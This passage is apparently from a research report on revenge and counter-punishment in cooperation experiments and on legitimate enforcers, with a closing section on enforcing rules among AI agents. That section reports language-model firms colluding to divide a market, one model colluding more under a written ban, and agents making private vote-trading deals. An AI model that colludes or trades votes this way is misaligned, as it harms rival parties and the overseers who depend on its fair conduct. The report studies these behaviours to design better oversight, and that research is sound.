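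Another dispute over Mathbot took longer to settle, because its developer disagreed with other editors about what it should do. Mathbot listed links that Wikipedia's guidelines discouraged, and other bots kept "fixing" them. Mathbot's developer defended the lists as useful to mathematicians. Dozens of people joined the argument, which sometimes became personal. After two months and 17,500 words, they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in the encyclopedia itself and keep its fuller lists on a separate page for the mathematics editors.

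## Can bystanders stop revenge by punishing it?

Bystanders can help contain revenge, but they seem to do so more by watching than by punishing. In experiments where everyone could see every sanction and punish anyone, players seldom punished on another person's behalf. Some of these groups still cooperated very well, apparently because people were less willing to avenge a sanction when the whole group could see they deserved it. But when players could keep punishing one another for five rounds, they ended up poorer than if nobody had contributed or punished.

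### Who may judge a sanction

In Nikiforakis's game, players could act in the last stage only against those who had punished them. This reply-only rule permits only revenge. Under an open rule, everyone sees every sanction and may punish anyone, so a bystander can penalize a player who fined a cooperator, failed to punish a free-rider or took revenge on a fair enforcer.

Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007), in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*, separated revenge from this kind of judging by changing what players could see. They put 120 students in Rennes into fixed groups of four for 20 rounds, using the Zurich rules. Most groups had a second punishment stage. Players' labels changed every round, so nobody could hold a grudge or build a reputation from one round to the next.

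| What players learned before the second punishment stage | What they could do with it | Average contribution, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had punished the others | Judge sanctions | 16.17 |
| (No second stage) | – | 15.49 |
| Every sanction | Judge sanctions and take revenge | 10.59 |
| Who had punished them | Take revenge | 7.21 |

Allowing revenge lowered contributions by 8.3 tokens when players could not judge one another's sanctions and by 5.6 when they could. Letting players judge sanctions raised contributions by 0.7 tokens when revenge was impossible and by 3.4 when it was possible, recovering about 40 per cent of the contributions lost to revenge. Each version had only six groups, so the gain from judging could be due to chance, though the loss from revenge is unlikely to be.

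Players who had punished less than the rest of their group tended to receive punishment points in the second stage, and then punished more in the next round. Under the reply-only rule, however, players who suffered revenge punished less in the next round.

But bystanders in the Rennes experiment had almost no chance to stop revenge. Players took revenge in the last stage, when nobody could respond, and by the next round the labels had changed. Bystanders could punish a player for letting a free-rider off, but not for avenging a sanction. To test whether bystanders can stop revenge, an experiment has to let them see it while they can still punish it.

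### A record that everyone can see

*In Broad Daylight* (Kamei and Putterman, 2015) came closer to such a test. In the experiment, 324 Brown University students played 15 rounds in fixed groups of four. Some groups played under a reply-only rule with labels that changed every round, while others played under an open rule and kept the same labels. In some versions, players could also see a record of contributions and sanctions from earlier rounds.

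| Average contribution, out of 20 | Reply-only rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control: punishers stay anonymous | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Second punishment stage, no record | 10.3 | 14.9 |
| Second punishment stage, with record | 13.7 | 18.3 |
| One punishment stage per round, with record | 16.5 | 16.7 |

Contributions fell well below the control in only one version, essentially Nikiforakis's design, which had a reply-only rule, a separate stage for revenge and no record. Adding a record raised contributions by 3.4 tokens under both rules. The version with the open rule, a second stage and a record did best and was the only one significantly better than its control.

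The record probably helped because it stopped players from punishing anonymously in the second stage. Under the open rule without a record, players could see who had punished in the first stage but not in the second, and they put off most of their punishment until the second, apparently to escape retaliation. With a record, the next round's screen showed who had punished whom in both stages. Players then punished earlier, and their total losses from punishment fell from 2.61 to 1.53 tokens per player per round.

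Players in that version avenged only 5.6 per cent of justified sanctions, those imposed by someone who had contributed more than the target. They were 7.6 times as likely to avenge an unjustified one. With a 5.6 per cent chance of an equal reply, removing one point in the earlier illustration costs the punisher an expected 0.39 points instead of 0.33, well below the half-point limit at which punishment stops sustaining cooperation.

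Kamei and Putterman found little sign that bystanders caused this restraint directly, by punishing people for unfair sanctions or for failing to punish. They suggest that seeing every sanction showed players whom the group thought it was right to punish. Players may also have held back because they feared punishment by bystanders, even if it never came. The experiment can't show whether seeing every sanction, being free to punish anyone or having fixed labels mattered most, because all three changed together.

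*Punishment Can Support Cooperation Even When Punishable* (Fu, Ji and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar experiment with 240 students in Tianjin that found a different pattern. Adding a second punishment stage did no significant harm under either rule, and all groups that could punish contributed more than those that could not. Under the reply-only rule, players avenged 28 per cent of justified sanctions and 62 per cent of unjustified ones. Under the open rule, with a record, they avenged 24 and 56 per cent respectively.

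The Tianjin players therefore distinguished between deserved and undeserved sanctions without seeing the whole pattern, which weakens the case that full information creates the distinction. Only ten groups played under each rule, so a moderate difference between the rules could have gone undetected.

Some evolutionary theorists argue that people keep enforcing norms because others punish them if they don't. The Tianjin results count against this. Players who punished nobody received, if anything, less punishment than others, and those who punished more also received more, even when their sanctions were justified. Kamei and Putterman describe a similar result from an earlier experiment by Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman. Players who had punished high contributors received about three times as much punishment as those who had punished low contributors, and players who hadn't punished anyone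 received the least.

### When bystanders police one another

In all of these games, the judges also had a stake in the contributions. Kamei and colleagues tested whether uninvolved third parties would hold one another to the norm, with 254 students in Newcastle, UK, and 262 in Sonipat, India.

Two players started with 40 points each, and each chose whether to send 16 to the other. The experimenters tripled any points sent. Either one or three third parties, with 60 points each, could spend one point to take three from either player. In a final version, the three third parties could also punish one another after seeing what each had done. The table shows a player's average earnings after punishment when the partner cooperated.

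| | UK: cooperate | UK: defect | India: cooperate | India: defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 72 | 88 | 72 | 88 |
| One third party | 70.4 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 84.2 |
| Three third parties | 68.0 | 66.0 | 66.9 | 67.7 |
| Three who can punish one another | 64.4 | 58.0 | 63.9 | 71.5 |

In the UK, each third party was less likely to punish a player who had exploited a cooperator when two other third parties were present, presumably because each hoped the others would do it. When the third parties could also punish one another, each punished about as often as a lone third party did. A player facing a cooperator then earned 6.4 points more by cooperating too, so mutual cooperation was an equilibrium, in which neither player gains by switching alone.

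Mutual defection remained an equilibrium as well, because a player facing a defector earned 26.4 points by defecting and 17.1 by cooperating. Cooperation therefore pays only if the chance that the partner cooperates is above

9.37 / (9.37 + 6.42) = 59 per cent,

where 9.37 and 6.42 are the exact gains from matching a defector and from matching a cooperator. In fact, 63 per cent of the UK players in this version cooperated, so cooperating was only just worthwhile. It was also no more common than in the other versions. The players met once and chose before any punishment took place, so they had no chance to learn that the incentives had changed.

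UK third parties punished a peer in 55 per cent of cases when the peer had punished an exploiter less than they had, and in 48 per cent when the peer had punished a mutual cooperator more than they had. In India, the figures were 61 per cent and only 26 per cent. Indian third parties therefore pressed one another to punish but did little to discourage punishing cooperators, and defection remained the better choice against any partner. With three third parties who couldn't punish one another, defection's advantage had nearly disappeared.

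Why the two countries differ is unclear. Kamei and colleagues suggest that norms of third-party punishment are weaker where extended family ties have historically been stronger, but they compared only one university in each country.

None of the players who lost points could retaliate, so the experiment did not test whether bystanders would protect an enforcer from revenge. It shows that bystanders can sometimes keep one another enforcing a rule.

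### How standing ends an exchange

The Brown and Tianjin players were less likely to avenge a sanction they deserved. Standing, a record of who is in the right, turns this tendency into a rule that a justified sanction does not count as a new offence. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it works as follows.

1. Both players start in good standing.
2. A player who defects against someone in good standing falls into bad standing.
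3. A player who defects against someone in bad standing stays in good standing, because the defection was justified.
4. A player in bad standing returns to good standing by cooperating.

Each player cooperates unless they are in good standing and the other player is not. The table applies this rule to the exchange in which A defects once by mistake. After that mistake, two tit-for-tat players would keep retaliating in turn indefinitely.

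| Round | A's move | B's move | A's standing afterwards | B's standing afterwards | A's points | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Good | Good | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Defect (by mistake) | Cooperate | Bad | Good | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Cooperate | Defect (justified) | Good | Good | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Good | Good | 3 | 3 |

The first three rounds match the earlier sequence. In round 4, a tit-for-tat player in A's position would copy B's defection. Under standing, A has no reason to defect because B did nothing wrong, so the exchange ends after one reply. Each player scores 11 points over the four rounds instead of 12. If one of them slips every 50 rounds or so, each averages about 2.98 points per round, compared with 2.25 for tit for tat.

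If A retaliated in round 4 anyway, A would fall back into bad standing and B could retaliate without committing an offence. The same applies to fines. In the three-person example, C stays in good standing after fining A because A had taken B's points. A's revenge counts as a second violation.

Standing depends on both sides having the same record. Suppose A cooperates in round 2 but B wrongly records a defection. B defects in round 3 and considers this justified. A sees an unprovoked defection and defects in round 4. B considers the matter closed because A cooperated in round 3, so B also sees an unprovoked defection and defects in round 5. Each believes the other started it, and they keep alternating defections as two tit-for-tat players would.

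Software agents could avoid this mistake more easily than people, because they can check an exact shared log. But they can't determine from the log whether advertising a product as "up to 40 per cent faster" was an offence.

### Punishing only when enough others will

Standing protects an enforcer only if the target accepts the rule. Punishing together with others can also give an enforcer some protection. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) models groups whose members punish together or not at all.

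Members willing to punish begin by sending a signal that lowers their own payoff, which discourages bluffing. If the number of signals reaches a threshold, those who signalled punish the free-riders together. Otherwise nobody punishes, and the signallers lose only what they gave up to signal. Each punisher also loses less as more people join in. Groups with enough willing punishers keep cooperating and do better than others, so willingness to punish can spread even if it starts out rare.

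The three-person example shows why numbers help against revenge. Acting alone, C expected to lose 10 + 30p points, where p is the chance that A hits back. If n enforcers split the cost of the fine equally, and A can afford to hit back at only one of them, chosen at random, each expects to lose

(10 + 30p) / n.

If revenge is as likely as not, that comes to 25 points for one enforcer, 8.3 for each of three and 5 for each of five. This illustration leaves out any further saving from acting together, which *Increasing returns to scale* (2016) examines in a related model. In that model, free-riders lost ground once the measure of the saving reached 1.3, and almost certainly died out once it reached 1.6.

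A threshold also prevents a single hostile member from imposing a sanction. But software makes both the signals and the threshold easy to fake. An agent can send a signal with almost no effort unless the platform charges for it, and one operator could run enough copies of an agent to reach the threshold alone. Punishing as a group may also provoke retaliation by a group, and then each enforcer's risk no longer falls as more enforcers join.

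### When bystanders disagree

The fifth version of the Rennes experiment is the best test of whether bystanders can stop revenge by punishing it. Five punishment rounds followed each contribution, and everyone could see and punish everything that had happened so far. Bystanders therefore had up to four chances to respond to a bad sanction and up to three to respond to revenge for a good sanction.

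Contributions averaged 9.93 tokens, compared with 15.49 when there was one anonymous punishment stage. Players received 4.11 punishment points each per contribution round, compared with 1.51, and so lost about 41 per cent of their first-stage earnings, not counting what they paid to assign points. Average earnings were negative in the early rounds and never reached the 20 tokens that players would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

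Players assigned about 0.77 points each in the first punishment round, slightly fewer in each of the next three, and 1.62 in the last. (The published table appears to list these figures in reverse order, since only the order given here matches the paper's text.) Denant-Boemont and colleagues think that players had put off some punishment until the last round, when nobody could respond.

One quarrel shows how much a justified enforcer could lose. Player A gave 12 tokens and player D gave nothing. A assigned D five punishment points, D replied with one, A answered with three, D with two and A with two more. Before punishment, A had 20.8 tokens and D had 32.8. Counting only the points they exchanged, A finished at about −0.4 and D at −3. The group's two other members could see every move and were free to intervene.

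Bystanders can also make a quarrel bigger. Members who benefit unequally from a project can sincerely disagree about who broke the rule. Suppose C fines A and A retaliates. One bystander thinks C's fine was fair and fines A for taking revenge, while another thinks it was unfair and fines C. There are now four sanctions instead of two, and others may want to punish either bystander. Standing doesn't help, because the two bystanders keep different records of who is in the right.

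Larger audiences make this worse, much as allies do. If the target retaliates against a quarter of sanctions and ten bystanders each have a 7.5 per cent chance of punishing whoever imposed one, each sanction draws one reply on average (0.25 + 10 × 0.075). If each reply is as large as the sanction it answers, the expected damage has no limit. A group that can't agree on who was right may do better to let one elected or central enforcer decide.

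## Does a legitimate authority reduce retaliation?

A legitimate authority probably reduces retaliation, but the main experiments on authority don't show this directly. People contribute more when they have elected the person who punishes them, and rules that protect high contributors from punishment help cooperation. In most of these experiments, however, punished players couldn't retaliate against a known enforcer, so the results don't show that people resent an authority's sanctions less.

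Legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to an enforcer, that it has the right to punish them. An authority may have this right, and it may also be protected from revenge and limited in whom it can punish. In the three-person example, C's expected loss from fining A rose with p, the chance that A would take revenge. If A and B had agreed beforehand that C could fine anyone who took points, C would have a right to punish, and p would fall if A respected the agreement. If the rules gave A no move after the fine, C would be protected, and p would be zero however angry A was. If the rules allowed fines only against people who had taken points, A could not fine C, and C could not fine the innocent B.

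### Why private punishment invites resistance

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke imagined people living without a government, where anyone could punish a wrongdoer. He wrote that resistance "makes the punishment dangerous, and frequently destructive, to those who attempt it", and Kamei and Putterman trace the modern worry about counter-punishment back to him. Locke thought these people lacked a settled law, an impartial judge and the power to carry out a judgment. An authority's limits, its right to punish and its protection fill roughly the same gaps.

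Thomas Hobbes was more pessimistic in *Leviathan* (1651). Without a common power, he argues, people attack first out of fear, much as two agents that distrust each other might each rush to report the other first. In a state of nature, everyone has the right to use force to protect themselves. The ruler's right to punish is this original right, which the ruler keeps when subjects lay theirs down, rather than a new right that subjects grant. But nobody can give up the right to defend their own body, so an offender may still resist punishment. Subjects do give up the right to defend one another against the ruler.

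A feud can keep growing when the target's allies also retaliate, but it dies out if only the target retaliates, at the usual rate of about one sanction in four. On Hobbes's account, an authority can prevent feuds even if offenders never accept their punishment, as long as their allies don't retaliate for them.

### Elected and randomly chosen monitors

Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman (2011) tested the right to punish separately from the other two. They ran a public goods game with 1,543 members of 50 Ugandan farmer associations, which sell their members' crops together. These farmers face a similar problem in daily life, because each can weaken the association by selling to a middleman instead.

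About ten farmers took part in each session. Each received 10 coins per round, worth about half a day's wage, and the experimenters doubled whatever the group contributed to a shared project and divided it equally. Some groups played all six rounds without punishment. In the others, a player chosen by lottery or secret ballot served as monitor for the last four rounds. The monitor could pay one coin to take three from a player. Monitors neither contributed to the project nor received a share of it, so they gained nothing by enforcing.

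| | Random monitor | Elected monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average contribution, compared with groups that had no monitor | +15.0% | +25.4% |
| Players punished in the first round with a monitor | 2.47 | 2.40 |
| Lowest contribution left unpunished in that round, in coins | 2.96 | 3.96 |
| Change in a player's contribution after a sanction, in coins | +0.57 | almost +1 |

Players contributed 9 per cent more under elected monitors than under random ones. The difference appeared in the first round with a monitor, before anyone had received a sanction. In the round before the vote, future elected monitors had given less than future random monitors (3.54 coins against 4.98), though nobody could see who had given what. Voters favored men and people who were richer, better educated or born in the village, but these traits did not predict how much a monitor's group contributed.

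Baldassarri and Grossman conclude that the election itself gave monitors more authority. But elected monitors were also slightly stricter, since the smallest contribution they left unpunished was about a coin higher. That could explain part of the later gap in contributions, but it could explain the first-round gap only if players had expected elected monitors to be stricter.

Players knew who the monitor was but could not reduce the monitor's earnings, whether the monitor was chosen by election or by lottery. The two versions differed only in how the monitor gained the right to punish. The closest evidence on resentment is that punished players raised their contributions more under an elected monitor, but some of them might still have taken revenge if the rules had allowed it.

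The two researchers also surveyed the farmers about their associations. Members who knew how their manager came to office were about 12 percentage points more likely to sell through the association. This fits the experiment's result, but active members would probably know more about the manager anyway.

### Limits on whom anyone may punish

In *Cooperation under alternative punishment institutions*, Casari and Luini (2009) tested a rule that restricts punishment without specifying who deserves it. They put 240 students in Siena into groups of five that changed every round. The students played ten rounds without punishment, then ten in which each token spent on punishment took three from its target. In one version, anyone could punish alone. In another, a request to punish took effect only if at least two members named the same target. Failed requests cost nothing, and the targets never learned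 of them.

Players contributed 8.46 tokens out of 20 when punishment needed two supporters and 4.46 when anyone could punish alone. The two-supporter rule blocked only 5.5 per cent of the punishment requested against players who had given nothing, but 73 per cent of that requested against players who had given more than 15. Across all versions, 70 per cent of requests to punish a group's highest contributor came from one person acting alone, compared with 12 per cent of requests to punish the lowest.

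The size of the gain is uncertain because two of the four sessions with the rule produced most of it. Contributions averaged 14.11 and 11.26 tokens in those two, and 5.89 and 2.57 in the others.

Some of the blocked attacks were probably revenge. Players couldn't tell who had punished them and never stayed with the same group, but those punished in one round targeted the highest contributor 3.8 per cent of the time in the next, compared with 1.8 per cent for those who had not been punished. Under the two-supporter rule, a player seeking revenge needs someone else who wants to punish the same person.

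Requiring more members to support a punishment protects cooperators better, but it soon protects free-riders too. Suppose each of the other four members independently wants to punish a free-rider with probability 0.6 and a cooperator with probability 0.1.

| Supporters needed, out of four | Chance that a free-rider is punished | Chance that a cooperator is punished |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 34% |
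| 2 | 82% | 5% |
| 3 | 48% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 13% | 0.01% |

In this illustration, requiring a second supporter prevents most attacks on cooperators and lets few free-riders escape. Requiring a third and fourth mostly helps free-riders. This may be why *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* reports the opposite of the Siena result. In that paper, contributions were highest when individuals could act alone, lower when a majority had to agree and lowest when everyone did. Groups often failed to reach agreement.

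Groups can also limit who may be punished. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009), in *Who to punish?*, let groups vote on this. In 160 group votes, no group allowed unrestricted punishment or any punishment of high contributors. Groups were reluctant to permit any punishment at first, but gradually came to allow it against low contributors. An earlier version of the research, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (Ertan, Page and Putterman, 2005), reports that a minority of groups never allowed it.

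Ertan and colleagues report that groups that allowed punishment only of low contributors reached some of the highest levels of cooperation and efficiency seen in this kind of research. But those groups chose the rule themselves, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with.

In *Legitimate punishment, feedback, and the enforcement of cooperation* (Faillo, Grieco and Zarri, 2013), players could punish only those who had contributed less than they had. Groups cooperated more and earned more under this rule than when anyone could punish anyone, which the researchers call "vigilante justice".

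Rules like these prevent the most common kind of revenge in the counter-punishment games. A free-rider who gave nothing can't retaliate by fining a cooperator who gave 20. This has the same effect as standing, but it doesn't depend on players remembering who was in the right. The rules don't limit the size of a sanction, so a player who falls one token short could lose a great deal and have no way to respond.

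The rule also depends on players seeing each other's contributions. Faillo and colleagues found that cooperation and earnings fell dramatically when players could no longer see what high contributors had given. This may be because players who can't see that others gave more have no evidence that their punishers were entitled to punish.

### Handing punishment to one member

Groups can also give one member more power to punish than the rest. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Building the Leviathan*, with 350 students in Maastricht who played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds. Each player began with a punishment power of 1, so each token they spent took one from the target. In some groups, players could voluntarily transfer part or all of this power to others. A player with a power of 4 took four tokens from the target for each one spent.

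Suppose four players each contribute all 20 of their tokens and a fifth contributes nothing. The experimenters multiplied contributions by 1.5 and shared them equally, so the free-rider has 44 tokens and the others have 24 each. Three of the cooperators have handed all their power to the fourth, whose power is now 4.

| | Power not transferred | Three cooperators transfer theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer spends 5 tokens, free-rider loses | 5 | 20 |
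| Free-rider spends 5 in revenge, enforcer loses | 5 | 5 |
| Enforcer's cost per token removed, without revenge | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Enforcer's cost per token removed, with revenge | 2.00 | 0.50 |

Without transfers of punishment power, punishing costs more than the half-token limit above which it tends to fail, even if nobody retaliates. With transfers, the cost just meets that limit even if the free-rider always retaliates. The supporters' transfers therefore partly protect the enforcer, because they make the enforcer's punishment heavier without strengthening the free-rider's retaliation.

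Cooperation declined steadily in groups that couldn't transfer power, but rose slightly in groups that could. Gross and colleagues also imposed the same transfers on 27 other groups, copying them from the groups that had chosen them. Cooperation in these 27 groups fell at a rate not significantly different from that in groups with no transfers.

In this comparison, the advantage of willingly granted power may come as much from choosing a good enforcer as from consent. Voluntary groups could pick someone who had already contributed and punished free-riders, while the copied power went to a player with no such record. Cooperation still declined in ten of the 27 voluntary groups. The successful groups more often gave the most power to the member who had punished free-riders most reliably.

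These are the only groups described here in which punished players could take revenge on a powerful enforcer. Players kept the same symbols throughout and saw who had punished whom, so they could retaliate in the next round. Free-riding was the main predictor of who was punished, which suggests that revenge against enforcers was not the main pattern, but the article gives no rate of retaliation. The most powerful members earned less than others, partly because they spent more on punishing.

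Giving all the power to punish to a random person helps less. *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment* (Fischer, Grechenig and Meier, 2016) compared peer punishment with a single authority in 48 groups of five in Bonn. Four members of each group contributed for 30 rounds. In half the groups those four could punish one another, and in the other half only the fifth member could punish. A lottery chose the fifth member, so the experiment tested concentrated power without an election.

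When everyone could see contributions accurately, peers sometimes punished players who had given more than average, but the authority did not. Contributions, total punishment and efficiency were still about the same whether peers or the authority punished. Most players already gave close to the maximum, so an authority had little room to improve the results.

Fischer and colleagues summarize three earlier comparisons that also used randomly chosen punishers. In two of them, contributions were higher with peer punishment. In the third, *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games*, contributions did not differ, but peers wasted more on punishing. That study concludes that a single designated punisher can sustain cooperation. *Strike one hundred to educate one* cites a meta-analysis in which peer punishment was more effective than central punishment, and other research in which an elected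 authority did better than peers.

Groups with one punisher also vary more, because everything depends on whether that person is willing to pay for enforcement.

### Small first sanctions and a shared list of wrongs

An authority can also make each sanction less provocative. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations used graduated sanctions, which start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of the offence. The users, or officials who answered to them, imposed these sanctions. Ostrom thought that a small first fine reminds a normally cooperative person of the rule, while a large one may cause resentment and make that person less willing to comply.

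Laboratory evidence supports opening with a light punishment. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, revenge grew with the size of the punishment. If the rates measured there held throughout, opening with a 10 per cent fine instead of a 60 per cent fine would reduce revenge by about 15 percentage points when a third party punishes and about 39 when the victim does. In Bonn, low contributors gave more after a sanction, but the increase was generally smaller when the sanction was heavy.

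Graduated sanctions may suit people who are mostly willing to cooperate. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted players by how they had behaved in an earlier game and put uncooperative ones together under rules modeled on Ostrom's. These groups cooperated when the experimenters imposed the rules and set high punishments, but failed to cooperate when members could vote on the rules. Uncooperative groups, which most need an authority, may therefore be the least likely to create a good one.

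Private enforcers also need to agree on what counts as an offence. In *What Is Law?* (2012), Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast model how a community could enforce rules without a central power to punish. A seller can cheat two buyers, and cheating becomes unprofitable only if both boycott the seller. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, so neither can be sure that the other will join in. An institution that publicly classifies acts as wrongful or acceptable can solve this problem without punishing anyone, provided its rulings are close enough to both buyers' own views. Kamei and colleagues cite related work by Hadfield and Weingast on medieval Iceland and gold-rush California, where people kept order with little or no help from a state.

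Hadfield and Weingast were explaining cooperation, but a shared classification should also limit feuds. In the earlier case with ten bystanders, each sanction drew one reply on average, so the expected damage had no limit. If a public ruling cut each bystander's chance of punishing the enforcer from 7.5 per cent to 1 per cent, and the target remained as likely to retaliate as before, a sanction would draw 0.35 replies on average and the total damage would be about 1.5 times the first sanction. A public ruling on whether "up to 40 per cent faster" is deceptive could likewise limit retaliation among sellers who disagree about the phrase.

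### Less revenge or more goodwill?

Most of the study designs can't show that elected or limited enforcers face less revenge, even if those enforcers bring more cooperation.

| Experiment | What the experimenters changed | What a punished player could do to the enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| Baldassarri and Grossman | Right to punish | Nothing |
| Casari and Luini | Limits (a second supporter) | Nothing, except punish a stranger in a later round |
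| Ertan and colleagues | Limits, chosen by vote | Not punish high contributors, under any rule the groups chose |
| Faillo and colleagues | Limits on punishers and targets | Punish only those who had given less |
| Gross and colleagues | Who held the power, and whether members had chosen them | Punish back in the next round |
| Fischer and colleagues | One punisher instead of several | Contribute less, which also hurt the other members |

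Voting may raise cooperation by itself. *Endogenous Institutions* (Iacobelli and Singh, 2022) compared monitors that groups of three chose with monitors that the experimenters assigned, using a two-round contribution game in 19 Nepali villages. Choosing the monitor raised cooperation by up to 22 per cent, but only when the three members were socially distant. Groups of close friends or relatives were 40 percentage points less likely to want a monitor.

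Choosing a monitor also increased players' cooperation in games where the experimenters assigned one, so the gain can't all have come from accepting a particular enforcer. The vote may have shown players that others wanted to cooperate, or made them feel part of a group.

People may also want to punish offenders personally, even when an authority would do it for them. In a third version of the Siena experiment, players could see how much punishment others had already given a target, but they mostly ignored this and punished about as much as before. Casari and Luini suggest that people get satisfaction from punishing. A victim who feels this way might take revenge on an offender whom an authority has already fined, and the offender might then retaliate against the victim.

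A direct test would add a stage to the Ugandan game in which punished players could pay to reduce the monitor's earnings. If they did so less often to elected monitors than to randomly chosen ones after sanctions of the same size, legitimacy would have reduced retaliation. Sanction size has to be held constant because, according to Kamei and colleagues, elected third parties punish free-riders more heavily. Heavier sanctions provoke more revenge, so an election could reduce retaliation by making the monitor legitimate but also increase it by making punishment harsher.

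### When the authority is selfish or mistaken

In most of the experiments the enforcer cannot profit from punishing, but real authorities often can. *Punishment*, a review, notes that in many small societies people who detect an offence may keep part of the fine. It describes an experiment in Liberia in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation when they received a flat fee, but not when they gained from the punishment itself. This matches the suspicion that American players showed towards paid punishers, and it suggests that an official title doesn't remove the problem of enforcers who profit from punishing.

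Mistakes are harder to avoid, since even an honest authority may have poor information. Fischer and colleagues tested this by making some reports of contributions false. When reports were 75 per cent accurate, a member who gave everything appeared to have given less in one round out of four. With four such members, at least one looked like a free-rider in 68 per cent of rounds. At 50 per cent accuracy, this happened in 94 per cent of rounds.

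Contributions under the authority fell with each drop in accuracy. At 75 per cent accuracy, peers punished more in the first half of the game and contributed more in the second, but the extra punishment left them no better off overall.

Wrongly punished people did not seem to turn against the authority. At the same level of accuracy, players who had given more than the average cut their next contribution by 1.7 tokens after a sanction from the authority, and by 3.5 if they had received none. Under peer punishment, the cuts were about the same with or without a sanction. Fischer and colleagues think players probably saw different motives behind the two kinds of sanction. An authority that fined a generous player might just want larger contributions, while a peer might be hostile. At 50 per cent accuracy, the authority's advantage disappeared.

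Protection from revenge also removes a check on bad enforcers. Under the reply-only rule, the Tianjin players retaliated against 28 per cent of justified sanctions and 62 per cent of unjustified ones. If the same rates apply to an enforcer that is right 90 per cent of the time, four-fifths of the revenge that full protection prevents would have followed justified sanctions. If the enforcer is right half the time, more than two-thirds would have followed unjustified ones. The split is even when the enforcer is right about 69 per cent of the time.

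Locke raised a similar objection to Hobbes's kind of ruler, arguing that people who fear harm from their neighbors gain little by submitting to someone far stronger whom nobody can judge. Kamei and colleagues note that people may have to enforce rules themselves again if the state is corrupt.

Elections can partly check a leader who is protected from revenge. In Hamman, Weber and Woon's *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods*, groups elected a member to decide how much everyone contributed. They mostly chose leaders who served the whole group and replaced those who did not bring about full contributions. But in some groups, a bare majority used its leader to exploit the contributions of the rest. Such a minority could not vote the leader out, and would have no way to resist a leader who was also fully protected from revenge.

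## What would backing for an AI enforcer consist of?

Backing for an AI enforcer consists of outside people and rules that authorize it to punish, limit how it punishes, provide a way to complain and protect it from retaliation. On a marketplace where agents from rival companies trade, the enforcer would need a public mandate, a verifiable identity, an accountable owner and no stake in the case. It would also need checked evidence, sanctions that start small, a right of appeal, a pause when the parties keep punishing each other and a person who can stop the process.

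Researchers have tested several of these parts on language-model agents, usually in combination, and some changed the agents' behavior a lot. But no experiment gave punished agents a way to strike back at the enforcer, apart from voting against it or contributing less. The claim that backing would reduce revenge among AI agents is therefore based on the human experiments and on reasoning about incentives.

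### A public mandate

A public mandate states who may punish, for what and how heavily. Without one, two agents can each believe they are enforcing the rules against the other.

Writing the rule down achieves little by itself. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had language models run two competing firms that made the same two products. Every round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as their combined output of it rose. The firms could earn more by dividing the market so that each made a different product.

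The experiment copies an earlier one in which the price was 100 minus half the combined output, each unit cost 40 or 50 to make, and no firm could make more than 100 units. If each firm has the lower cost for a different product, these figures give the following profits per round.

| | Price of each product | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete in both products | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Each firm makes only its cheaper product | 70 | 1,800 |
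| One firm is suspended and the other makes both | 72.5 and 77.5 | 3,025 for the remaining firm |

The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules and scored collusion from 0 (no sign of it) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban only | Ban with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

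The written ban was part of each firm's instructions. Firms run by GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the ban than without it, scoring 3.60 instead of 2.93. Under enforcement, a separate program read the market figures each round and warned, fined or suspended firms whose output looked like market division. The researchers fixed the list of penalties in advance, and every round the firms received a notice of their status and how to recover from a penalty. The researchers introduced all of this at once, so the experiment can't show how much the published rules added to the fines.

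A mandate that sets clear penalties can still fail if it is vague about offences. For example, a ban on deceptive claims might not define "deceptive".

### No stake in the case

An enforcer that gains from punishing has a reason to punish the innocent, so its targets have a reason to distrust it. In the market above, suspending one firm would roughly double the other's profit. If a firm could get its rival suspended for five rounds with a false report, it would gain about 7,900, more than it earns in five ordinary rounds. The enforcing program had nothing to gain from punishing, and the firms couldn't report each other.

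In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested enforcers that did have a stake. Five agents played a public goods game, and one of them, the manager, saw every contribution. The manager could spend up to 10 tokens a round on punishment and 10 on rewards, and each token changed the target's earnings by three. In most versions, the agents elected a manager every five rounds.

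The managers improved cooperation, though less than the paper's headline result suggests. Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 per cent of cases when they had no manager and couldn't talk, and in 100 per cent when they had a manager and could talk. But in a separate test, talking alone raised the figure to 95 per cent. For Qwen Plus agents, talking alone raised it from 0 to 62 per cent, and they reached between 56 and 76 per cent with a manager.

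Groups of five different models give a fairer comparison, because they could talk in both versions. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. Without one, the rate was 80.5 to 90 per cent in the five groups that included Qwen and 99.5 per cent in the group without Qwen. But contributing even a single token counted as cooperation, and each group without a manager played only twice.

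Paying the manager 5 extra tokens a round encouraged private bargaining, often for votes. The table counts deal offers per 100 turns.

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
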